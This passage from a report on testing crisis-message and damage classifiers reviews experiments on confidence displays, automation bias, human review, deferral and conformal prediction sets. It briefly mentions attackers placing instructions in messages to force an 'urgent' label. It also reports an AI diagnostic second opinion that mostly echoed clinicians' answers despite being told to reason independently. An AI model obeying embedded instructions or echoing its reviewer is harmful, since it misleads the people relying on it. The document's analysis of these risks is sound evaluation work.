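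The team therefore adds 24 urgent messages to make 30. If the classifier flags all of them, its miss rate could still be about 10%. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n urgent messages is (1 − m)ⁿ. For m = 10% and n = 30, that is about 4%, so a classifier this poor would occasionally pass. As a rule of thumb, a test with no misses rules out miss rates above roughly 3/n. The team would need about 60 urgent messages to rule out miss rates above 5%, and about 300 to rule out rates above 1%.

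If the team takes the extra messages from those the classifier has already flagged, it will never find an urgent message that the classifier missed. If staff pick cases from memory, they will tend to choose the obvious ones. The safest method is to keep reading random messages until 30 are urgent. If 3% of messages are urgent, this means reading about 1,000, which takes each reader a little over four hours at 15 seconds a message. Records of phone calls or field visits can provide further cases found without the classifier.

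The extra messages should count towards the miss rate but not towards precision. In the combined sample, 30 of the 50 flags are correct, so precision is 60%. Among 10,000 ordinary messages, 300 would be urgent and about 1,000 others would be wrongly flagged, so precision would be at most 23%. A manager who planned staffing around the 60% figure would have far too few people to read the flags.

Small language groups need extra messages for the same reason. If a random sample contains 10 messages in one language and the classifier gets 3 wrong, the interval for its error rate runs from 11% to 60%. With 30 errors in 100 messages, it narrows to 22%–40%. Noora Health's test had only 11 emergencies in Punjabi, and the interval for the system's recall ran from 45% to 100%. A team with so few examples should have a person read all the messages in that language until it has more data.

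The team can use the same labels to check the model's stated confidence. If the model assigns 90% confidence to 50 labels and only 38 are right, its accuracy on them is 76%, with an interval of 63 to 86%. The team should then hide or correct the confidence figure, since it can influence the people who see it. It should also rerun the model on the saved messages after every announced update, and monthly in case of an unannounced one. The team will need new samples as the crisis changes.

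### What the test cannot show

The intervals are valid only if future messages resemble those in the sample. Someone who wants to deceive the system can violate that condition by studying which messages get through and changing their own. They can also include instructions to the model in a message, such as an order to label it urgent.

The people who label the sample may also be deceived. If the two readers did not know Myanmar's state media, they might label a piece of propaganda as credible. If the classifier gave it the same label, the test would record a correct answer. A reader with local knowledge can help, as the information unit did with GANNET. The team can also test the classifier on known false reports. This can reveal weaknesses, but it can't show that the classifier would catch new kinds of deception.

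New deceptive content is easy to produce. *Disasters and Disinformation* (Landicho and Trajano, 2025) reports that misleading AI-generated content spread widely after the Myanmar earthquake. False reports can also be unintentional. According to Hugging Face, difficulties with communication and transport led to false reports of collapsed buildings in Turkey, which seriously hampered search and rescue.

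A team needs evidence from outside the text to judge whether a report is true. It can call the sender back, check who first published the claim or ask a local organisation to look. Ten websites that copied one government statement count as one source. But a team that discards every unverified call for help will abandon people who are telling the truth. It makes more sense to queue unverified calls for a quick call-back, and to require confirmation before publishing a claim as fact.

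The test also leaves out people who never send a message. The 2023 earthquakes killed at least 8,476 people in Syria, but Al-Emadi and colleagues studied only Turkey because so little social media data was available from Syria.

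## Experiments on showing users a classifier's confidence and limits

A team that has tested its classifier can show staff a confidence score beside each flag, explain where the tool tends to fail, or do both. Researchers have tested whether this information helps people accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, mostly in short online tasks with members of the public. The results are mixed, partly because the experiments measure different things.

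### Making scores match frequencies

Developers use a reliability diagram to check whether scores match observed frequencies. They sort items with known outcomes into groups by score, then plot the share of each group that has the condition against the group's average score. The points lie on the diagonal if the scores are calibrated and below it if the scores are too high.

For example, an agency might inspect 400 buildings that a damage classifier scored above 0.5. The last column shows the scores after a correction called temperature scaling.

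| Buildings | Average score | Share damaged | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 56% | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 66% | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 76% | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 90% | 0.91 |

The expected calibration error summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between score and observed share, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |share with the condition in group m − average score in group m|,

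where n_m is the number of items in group m and n is the total. Here it is about 0.10 before the correction and 0.01 after it.

Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by a single number, T, which developers choose so that the scores best fit the known outcomes. In this example T is 2, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or a score of 0.75. The correction brings the scores closer to the actual frequencies, but it keeps the buildings in the same order, so the tool is no better at telling them apart.

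Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot correct for a change in the base rate like the one in the earthquake example, where a score of 0.5 came to mean a probability of 2%. Platt scaling can, because it adds a constant as well as changing the scale. Isotonic regression is more flexible still and can fit any curve that never falls as the score rises, but with few labelled items it may fit chance patterns. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) used isotonic regression on a model that forecasts rain, which reduced the calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 while accuracy stayed at about 80%.

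### When calibrated scores are not enough

Nizri and colleagues then tested whether people acted differently on the calibrated scores. In one experiment, 150 online workers in the United States imagined planning an outdoor activity, saw the model's estimated chance of rain and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. In another, 175 workers acted as loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw the model's estimated chance of repayment and could then revise their rating. Everyone judged 20 cases, learned the outcome of each and rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

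The main measure was the correlation between the model's predictions and each person's ratings. Calibration alone raised it marginally for rain and lowered it slightly for loans. The correlation was highest when the researchers calibrated the scores and then adjusted them using prospect theory. This version did significantly better than all the others, except that for loans it did not clearly beat the adjustment alone. The researchers show the size of these differences only in charts. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between versions, except that they were lower for a control version with random outcomes.

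Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A common formula for the weight people give a stated probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.71, a value estimated from a survey of Americans, people treat a stated 90% as if it were about 79%, and a stated 10% as if it were about 17%. To correct for this, the display shows a calibrated 79% chance of rain as about 90%, which people then treat as about 79%. The researchers used an approximate inverse of this distortion, which would show about 93% instead.

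The higher correlation shows that people followed the model more closely, but not that they made better decisions. Part of the increase may also come from the correction moving most scores towards 0 or 100%, since a wider spread of predictions tends to raise a correlation even if people respond to each number as they did before.

The corrected numbers are also unsafe to use in a calculation. They may help someone who acts on an impression of the number, but they mislead someone who compares it with a threshold. For example, a field officer who visits every building with at least a 10% chance of severe damage would skip one with a calibrated chance of 12%, because the correction would display it as 6%. An agency that has worked out a threshold should show calibrated scores, or just show whether each building is above or below the threshold.

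### Confident errors

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI 2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues report a much larger effect of calibration. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering alone, participants saw advice from a simulated AI that described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their answer. The advice was right for 10 of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone were right about 26% of the time.

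The researchers called a label calibrated if it showed high confidence for correct advice or low confidence for wrong advice, and miscalibrated if it did the reverse.

| | Calibrated (8 puzzles) | Miscalibrated (7 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 47% | 25% |
| Odds ratio, following wrong advice against rejecting it | 0.14 | 0.46 |
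| Odds ratio, rejecting right advice against following it | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The last row covers people whose first answer was wrong. A ratio above 1 means they rejected correct advice more often than they accepted it, so a low-confidence label led many of them to discard advice that would have helped.

This experiment shows convincingly that confidence labels influence people. It is weaker evidence about calibrated systems, because the researchers used "calibrated" to describe the label on a single puzzle rather than accuracy across many cases with the same score. Every participant used the same simulated system, and only 8 of its 15 high or low labels correctly indicated whether its answer was right. A participant who had worked this out would have ignored the labels. Even a well-calibrated classifier is wrong on one in ten of the items it scores at 0.9, and on those items its users would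 face the same confident errors as people in the miscalibrated condition. A direct test would give one group a system with dependable labels and another group one without them. The puzzles also came in a fixed order, and, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge, differences in difficulty may have affected the results.

Participants rated high-confidence advice more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale). They rated calibrated advice only slightly more useful than miscalibrated advice (2.21 versus 2.09). A supplier that judged its tool by user satisfaction would therefore have a reason to make it sound more certain.

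Fregosi and colleagues discuss a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in which people sometimes made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. Exaggerated confidence could plausibly help if people otherwise give good advice too little weight. But it also makes wrong advice more persuasive, so an agency would need to know how its own staff respond before it could expect a benefit.

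### Warnings about what a tool cannot do

An agency can tell staff about a tool's weaknesses in advance instead of scoring each item. Ventura and colleagues tested this with the skin-lesion classifier whose predictions slight rotation or blurring of an image could change. They gave each of 418 adults, a representative UK sample, one of five introductions. The introductions contained no examples, two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, one of each, or one of each plus a demonstration of the weakness. Participants then rated 15 predictions from 0 to 100 for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy.

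People who saw the demonstration trusted the predictions about 6 points more than people who saw no examples. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the warning, because only one of the two groups had seen examples. The fairer comparison is with people who saw one prediction of each kind but no warning. That difference was about 2 points and not statistically significant. The warning may have made the developers seem more honest, or it may have had no effect.

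The researchers also measured the gap between the trust ratings and the tool's actual performance, using six benchmarks such as accuracy and recall. The introductions affected this gap on only some benchmarks. On average, they explained about 3% of the variation in the gap, while the particular set of 15 cases explained about 31%. Participants' calibration did not improve over time, which is unsurprising because they never learned the correct diagnoses. They also made no diagnoses of their own, so the study can't show whether a warning changes reliance.

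Warnings on individual predictions can show users which ones to doubt, which a general warning cannot. Harris, Capiola and colleagues tested such warnings in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*. They had 130 online workers check a model's labels for sets of 15 animal pictures, with 18 seconds per set. Five labels in each set were wrong, and these always had a yellow border to indicate low confidence. Half the participants saw errors on cats and dogs, which the model was built to recognise, and the other half saw errors on animals it was not built to recognise, such as squirrels.

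Participants who saw errors on unfamiliar animals rated their understanding of the model higher than the other group did, at 3.18 out of 5 compared with 2.85. They also took less time over each correction, at 9.1 seconds compared with 9.6. But they corrected an average of only 4.25 of the five errors, compared with 4.57 in the other group. The differences are small, and Harris and colleagues suggest that the lower performance could reflect complacency or chance. Still, an agency should not assume that staff who can explain a tool's weakness will catch more of its errors.

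Some participants checked every picture even though the model had flagged all its mistakes. That was inefficient in the experiment, but it would often be wise in the field, because a damage classifier may miss a collapsed ground floor under an intact roof without reporting low confidence.

### Confidence aligned with the user's own

People who use calibrated scores sensibly can still make poor decisions. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) attribute this partly to users knowing things the classifier doesn't. Suppose an officer has formed her own view of 200 buildings, and a classifier has scored half of them 0.3 and the other half 0.6.

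| Officer's own view | Score 0.3 | Score 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Probably sound | 12 of 80 damaged (15%) | 18 of 40 damaged (45%) |
| Probably damaged | 18 of 20 damaged (90%) | 42 of 60 damaged (70%) |
| All buildings | 30 of 100 damaged (30%) | 60 of 100 damaged (60%) |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated, as the bottom row shows. The officer's judgement is also informative, since 75% of the buildings she thinks are damaged really are, compared with 25% of the others. But among the buildings she thinks are damaged, those the classifier scored lower are more likely to be damaged. This could happen if she thinks a building with an intact roof is damaged only when residents have told her about cracked columns, whereas when the roof is broken, her judgement and the classifier's score are based on the same evidence.

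If her team can visit only 20 buildings, she will naturally choose from those that she thinks are likely to be damaged and that have a high score from the classifier. She can expect to find 14 damaged buildings. If the team instead visited the 20 buildings that she thinks are damaged but that have a low score, she could expect to find 18.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a decision rule monotone if greater confidence, whether the person's or the classifier's, never makes the person less inclined to act. They argue that rational people follow such rules, and prove that in some situations every monotone rule is worse than the best possible one, even with perfect calibration. The remedy is human alignment, which requires that when both confidence values are at least as high in one group of cases as in another, the condition is at least as common there. If the violations are no larger than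 α, apart from a small share of cases, some monotone rule comes within

α × (C_FN + 1.5 × C_FP)

of the best expected result, where C_FN and C_FP are the costs of a miss and a false positive.

Developers can achieve alignment by calibrating the scores separately for each level of the user's confidence, a form of multicalibration. The officer's display would then show 15%, 45%, 70% or 90%, and she could start with the highest numbers. She would have to give her own view before the system shows a score, and developers would need enough past cases at each level of confidence to estimate the frequencies.

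The original evidence that alignment improves decisions is limited. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans on four tasks. The table shows the largest alignment violation in each task and the AUC of the classifier alone, people alone, and people after seeing the classifier's confidence.

| Task | Largest violation | Classifier | People | People with classifier |
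|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a city | 0.013 | 84.4% | 79.0% | 84.7% |
| Date a painting | 0.058 | 86.7% | 72.7% | 82.0% |
| Detect sarcasm | 0.224 | 89.9% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Judge a person's income | 0.298 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 79.9% |

People did better with the classifier than without it in every task, but they beat the classifier alone only in the city task, which had the smallest violation. The researchers take this as support for their theory, but the margin was 0.3 points and the other tasks do not fit the pattern well. People fell furthest short of the classifier with paintings, where the violation was fairly small, and almost matched it on income, where the violation was largest. The four tasks also differ in many other ways, so they cannot settle the question, and the researchers urge caution about their conclusions until someone varies alignment within a single task.

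*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) assigned about 400 people to four groups and had them guess the colour of a card drawn from a pile they could only partly see. An AI gave its confidence, and the researchers changed the mix of cards people saw to vary alignment, meaning how well the AI's confidence matched people's own. They found that alignment influenced how useful the AI's assistance was. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds, using data from two studies with human participants, that a learner who assumes perfect alignment can find a good decision rule more efficiently even when alignment is imperfect, as long as a weaker form of it holds.

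The user's confidence may not stay independent of the classifier's. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) proposes that people's confidence in their own judgement drifts towards the confidence an AI displays. If this happens to the officer after weeks of using the tool, her stated view will reflect less of what she learned from residents, and the frequencies in the table will no longer apply.

### One error, early or late

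People also judge a classifier by the mistakes they see. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 364 online participants, who acted as military operators looking for security threats or as moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw a classifier label 14 images. In most groups, it made one false positive, either mild or severe, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. The remaining participants saw no errors. Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5.

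Average trust was 3.03 in the severe-error conditions and 3.27 in the mild-error ones. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. In the military role, a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error. In the social media role, the drop was 0.55 points and not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the roles differed, because each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people.

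Severity had a small effect. Freel and colleagues report an effect size of 0.04, but their test statistic implies about 0.01, or around 1% of the variation left after accounting for the other factors. When they excluded people who saw no errors, the combined effect of severity and timing was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08).

A rational user who saw one mistake in 14 images would estimate the same error rate wherever in the sequence the mistake came. If she initially considered every error rate equally likely, her estimate after k errors in n images would be (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 12.5% after one error in 14 and about 6% after none. Fourteen images are too few for a precise estimate, since one error is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 31%. Late errors deserve more weight only if the classifier's performance may have changed, for example after a software update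 or a move to a new district.

A severe error is no better evidence than a mild one of how often the tool fails, but it can show the user that failures do more harm than she had thought. She would then be right to demand stronger evidence before acting on a flag. Researchers can't tell from a single trust rating whether a user is responding in this sensible way or mistakenly believes that the tool fails more often.

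The effect of timing could mislead a search team. If the team visits buildings from highest score to lowest, most of its false positives will come late in the day. The officer might become convinced that the tool has got worse, even though it performed as expected. She could guard against this by comparing the day's total of false positives with the number the agency predicted. The experiment covered only false positives, so it doesn't show how people would react to misses.

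### From online participants to field staff

None of these experiments tested trained staff doing their own jobs. Online participants had little to lose, worked with the tool for less than an hour and usually knew nothing about a case beyond what was on the screen. A clinician or engineer can often see that a confident output is absurd. Staff also learn the outcomes of some cases over weeks, and they answer to colleagues and the public for their mistakes. These differences could make staff's reliance more appropriate than the participants'.

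Other differences point the opposite way. Harris and colleagues gave participants 18 seconds to sort pictures of cats and dogs, which does not reproduce the pressure of a night shift after an earthquake. Tired staff with hundreds of cases may rely on a score more heavily than a paid volunteer with 20. Professional training does not guarantee skill with probabilities either, since physicians did no better than students on the test-result problems described earlier. The finding most likely to apply to humanitarian work is that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy. The size of the effect and the benefit of any particular display would need to be tested in that setting.

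A field study could randomly assign teams to different displays, such as a plain flag, a calibrated score, or a score with a warning about the local conditions in which the tool fails. It would have to record what each person saw, what they did and how long it took. In at least a sample of cases, it would also have to record what they thought before seeing the display. It would need the truth about each case, including a random sample of unflagged ones. The main outcome measured should be the harm from missed cases and wasted visits rather than a trust rating.

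Such a study would need to be large. If a new display reduced the share of wrong flags that staff follow from 40% to 30%, researchers would need about 350 wrong flags in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That means about 480 flags per group in the district where 27% of flags are right, and about 3,100 in the district where 89% are right. The numbers would be higher because decisions by the same team tend to be similar.

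Misses are harder to study because they are rare. With severe damage in only one of every 470 unflagged buildings, inspectors would have to visit 47,000 to find 100 misses. Researchers could instead insert past cases with known outcomes, including some the classifier missed, into training exercises, and run the exercises at both the start and end of a shift. A tuberculosis programme would be a good place to begin, because it can keep X-rays with confirmed laboratory results and use the same images to test different displays on staff.

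## Experiments on combining human judgement with a classifier

Experiments comparing people, classifiers and the two combined have mostly found that the combination does not make better decisions than the stronger of the two alone. Organisations often promise that a person will review every output before anyone acts on it, as the Home Office does for age estimates. This promise assumes that the combination is better.

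### When the combination does better

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation of the scores.

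The pooled value was −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination would score an average of 2.3 points below the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. The combinations did beat people working alone (g = 0.64), so the AI usually helped the people.

The result reversed when people were better at the task than the AI, with the combination outperforming both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did much worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research, in both of which the AI was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI.

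A possible explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own answer. *Man and machine* (2026), which discusses judges who receive algorithmic advice, offers some support. Among 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant facts that it did not. Weaker judges more often jailed defendants with an out-of-state address, although the address was a weak predictor of misbehaviour before trial. An engineer inside a damaged building has evidence that a satellite map lacks, so her review should improve decisions, but a volunteer looking at the same image as the classifier may add much less.

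Comparing the combination with the stronger of the two is a demanding standard, because an agency doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its classifier is stronger. It would have to test both on the same local cases to find out. In a small experiment, the higher score is also partly due to luck, so it slightly overstates both the stronger one's accuracy and the combination's loss.

More recent experiments show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. They also excluded simple classifiers, so the update is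 more relevant to sorting messages with a language model than to reading X-rays with CAD software.

### Following a strong model too rarely

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, show how a person's review can lower accuracy. They analysed 2,199 answers that 315 online workers gave to multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning in ChatBench, an earlier experiment by Chang and colleagues. The workers first answered alone, getting 61.2% right, and stated their confidence. They then saw a response from one of two language models and gave a final answer.

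| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Workers with the model | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Simulated rule for choosing between their answers | 87.7% | About 78.1% |

When workers disagreed with GPT-4o, the stronger model, they followed it about 70% of the time. The simulated rule followed it in 92% of disagreements and would have recovered most of the lost accuracy. With the weaker model, the rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the workers. The rule used only two numbers for each question, while the workers could read the model's answer and see when its reasoning was poor.

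Nobody used the rule to make real decisions. A field officer could not apply it to a new building, because one of its two numbers was the model's accuracy on that exact question, which the researchers had measured by asking the model the question up to 50 times and checking the answers. Still, the results show that telling staff to trust a classifier more can help with one system and do harm with another.

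### Two opinions from the same evidence

When a reviewer and a classifier rely on the same evidence, as with the damage maps of Venezuela, their agreement is weaker confirmation that the classifier is right. The mistake of treating such judgements as independent is called correlation neglect.

Suppose an officer studies a photograph and puts the chance of severe damage at 80%, and a classifier that analyses the same photograph also gives 80%. Let λ be the share of the classifier's evidence that she already has. If the two are equally well informed and damage was as likely as not to begin with, the model used by Kong and colleagues gives

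combined log-odds = (officer's log-odds + classifier's log-odds) / (1 + λ),

where log-odds are the logarithm of the odds.

| Share of the classifier's evidence she already has | Combined chance of damage |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Half | 86% |
| All | 80% |

An officer who ignores the overlap will arrive at 94% in every row. If her agency requires 90% certainty before it demolishes a building, she could approve a demolition on evidence that supports only 80%.

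The effect on ordinary accuracy is usually smaller. In the same model, a person who is right 76% of the time alone might work with a classifier that is right 67% of the time. If she gives the classifier's evidence full weight when she already has 90% of it, her accuracy falls to about 75%. If she has none of it, her accuracy rises to about 80%. Some distrust of a weak classifier that mostly repeats what she knows would therefore protect her accuracy.

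The workers' main problem in the experiment was probably under-reliance rather than correlation neglect. They gave the models' evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. Kong and colleagues estimate that only 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's overlapped with the workers' own, and the data rule out the possibility that workers ignored this overlap completely. The overlap is presumably much greater when a person and a classifier examine the same satellite image, as happened with the MapSwipe volunteers. An agency can reduce it by giving the reviewer information the classifier didn't have, such as a photograph of the façade or a resident's account by phone.

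### Radiologists who follow wrong advice

Professional experience does not reliably protect people from the opposite mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They rated how suspicious each one looked on the standard BI-RADS scale, while seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, which built up the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

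| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Over the last 40 mammograms, these rates imply an overall accuracy of about 62%, 64% and 71%. A reader who copied every suggestion would have been right on 70% of them. The less experienced readers thus rejected some correct suggestions while accepting most of the wrong ones.

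The experiment shows clearly that wrong advice can sway experts, but it is not a reliable measure of how large the effect would be in a clinic, because the researchers invented the suggestions and chose the error rate. The table also compares wrong advice with right advice, so part of the gap is probably due to the right suggestions helping readers.

Warnings may not stop people from following an AI system's wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays did so even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. The review also reports that an assistant for pathologists improved their overall performance but led them to accept wrong suggestions on hard cases.

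A newer mammography study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, asked trainee radiologists why they revised their readings after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, two common reasons, given about equally often, were that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI. A supervisor could wrongly take that extra confidence as a sign that the trainee had re-examined the image.

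An agency could measure automation bias among its own staff with the design used in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). Nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans with and without commercial software, at least four weeks apart. The software produced at least one false positive on half of the scans. Because every reader also works without the software, this design can separate the software's benefits from its harms.

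### Judging before seeing the output

The simplest safeguard is to hide the classifier's output until the reviewer has examined the case and recorded her decision and how sure she is. If the output agrees with her decision, the decision stands. If it differs, she looks again and either changes her answer or gives a reason for keeping it. The agency stores both answers.

Having people judge a case before they see a classifier's output prevents the output from shaping their first impression, but it does not stop them from deferring to it afterwards. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles alone and then saw a language model's label and explanation. When the model was right, the share of their answers that matched the reference labels rose from 68% to 76%. When it was wrong, the share fell from 26% to 18%. The model matched the reference labels for only 49% of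 the articles, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. People also became more confident after seeing the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Committing to an answer can also make people reluctant to accept good advice. Kong and colleagues analysed answers from ChatBench workers who had all made their own judgement before seeing the model's answer, and found that they gave the models too little weight. The analysis did not compare them with people who saw the model's answer first, so it can't show that the order caused this.

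*AI as teammate in medical diagnosis* (2025) reports a randomised trial that compared giving doctors the AI's opinion before and after they made their own judgement. Doctors scored 85% for diagnostic accuracy when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% without AI. The AI alone scored 87%. The differences between the three results that involved AI were not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that doctors make more accurate decisions when they judge first.

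The trial also exposed a flaw in the second opinion, which the system gave after receiving the clinician's diagnoses. The system's final write-up completely overlapped with those diagnoses in 48% of the cases checked, despite an instruction to reason independently, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. If the prompt includes the reviewer's answer, the model's agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right, so the software should produce and store its output before it receives her answer.

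The better argument for having reviewers judge first is that it gives the agency the record it needs to tell whether they correct the classifier's errors or just approve its outputs. Judging first may add only a little time. Clinicians in the trial took 688 seconds per case when they went first and 631 seconds when the AI did, but the difference was not significant in the main analysis.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

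A classifier can also abstain from deciding a case if the team sets two score thresholds instead of one. It flags cases that score above the upper threshold, leaves those below the lower one unflagged, and passes the rest to a person to decide. Staff then spend their time on the cases where the classifier's output is least certain.

Deferral helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the classifier on the cases passed to her. She may be less accurate on these than on messages overall, because messages that are hard for the classifier may be vague or incomplete and therefore hard for her too. For example, suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 messages and is right on 95% of the 800 it labels with high confidence and 60% of the other 200, which makes 880 correct. If a reviewer who is right on 80% of all messages were equally accurate on those 200, the total would rise to 920. If she got only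 65% of them right, the total would be 890, and her 200 reviews would add 10 correct labels instead of 40.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people working without AI did worse on the same items that the model was unsure about. An agency should therefore test its staff on the cases the classifier defers to them, because their average accuracy across all cases could overstate their accuracy on these.

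The evidence for deferral itself is thin. Cresswell and colleagues criticise an earlier test because its researchers had hand-picked the images. The two meta-analyses offer indirect support. In the first, only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average result was positive (g = 0.22) but not statistically significant. In the second, studies that divided the work had better results than those that didn't (p = 0.031). That comparison is exploratory, and dividing a task into parts is not quite the same as deferring uncertain cases.

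Abstention also doesn't catch confident errors. If a building with a collapsed ground floor gets a very low damage score, nobody will review it. The agency must also decide what happens to deferred cases that staff don't reach. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants had 10 minutes to check the requirements in a court case, and the website marked any unfinished ones as satisfied. A relief agency needs a default that does the least harm, such as continuing a family's rations until someone checks a suspected duplicate.

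Some researchers would go further and control when people see the output. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) develops a method that learns from past decisions when to show it.

### A short list of possible labels

Instead of abstaining, a classifier can give the reviewer a set of labels that might be right. Conformal prediction is a way of building these sets so that they contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A team with a classifier that scores each building for four grades of damage could proceed as follows:

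1. Inspect 99 randomly chosen buildings and record the true grade of each.
2. For each building, subtract the classifier's score for the true grade from 1. A high result means that the classifier gave the truth little support.
3. Sort the results from lowest to highest and take the 90th. With n buildings and an accepted error rate α, the position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. If the 90th result is 0.75, include in every later set each grade that scores at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

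| Building | Undamaged | Minor | Major | Destroyed | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.80 | Destroyed |
| B | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Minor, major |
| C | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.15 | Undamaged, minor, major |

The method works even if the scores are not calibrated probabilities, but it assumes that the new building and the 99 inspected ones are exchangeable. This means the new building's result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The assumption fails if the team inspects 99 houses on the coast and then uses the sets for apartment blocks in Caracas, where much of the damage can't be seen from above.

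The guarantee also holds only on average. In the district where 2% of buildings have severe damage, a program that always answers "not severe" would more than meet a 90% guarantee while still missing every severely damaged building. To avoid this, the team can run the procedure separately on severely damaged buildings, but a random sample of 99 buildings would contain only about two of them.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested these sets with 450 paid participants on three tasks: recognising objects, naming the emotion in a comment and classifying names in a sentence. Participants saw no advice, a fixed list of three labels or a conformal set. On all three tasks, conformal sets led to higher accuracy than fixed lists that contained the right answer equally often. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists, but the model's first choice was right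 67.2% of the time. The model was also more accurate than the participants at classifying names. People with conformal sets were more accurate than the model only at recognising objects. The sets helped most when they contained a single label.

Other results are less encouraging. Zhang and Kamali (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found that prediction sets were no better than a single suggested label on easy images, but had some advantage on images unlike the model's training images, especially when the sets were small. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* tested the sets on cervical cell samples and found that they reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones. A clinician might then order tests for a condition that no expert would have considered. *Conformal Prediction and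 Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that researchers still don't clearly understand how these sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

The sets can also help some groups more than others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, found that this inequality grew when they made the sets equally likely to contain the right answer for every group. To reach the same rate for a group that the model classifies less accurately, the sets need more labels, and longer sets help people less. The researchers recommend equalising the size of the sets instead. But if a search team used equal-sized sets and more of them wrongly left out "destroyed" in one neighbourhood, people there might wait longer for help.

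### Where to spend a limited number of reviews

All these safeguards take time that a relief team may not have. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* reports that court staff typically spend about four minutes on a case. At that pace, reviewing the 10,000 buildings of the first district in the earthquake example would take 667 hours. In one eight-hour day, two people could review 240 buildings at four minutes each, or all 10,000 at less than six seconds each.

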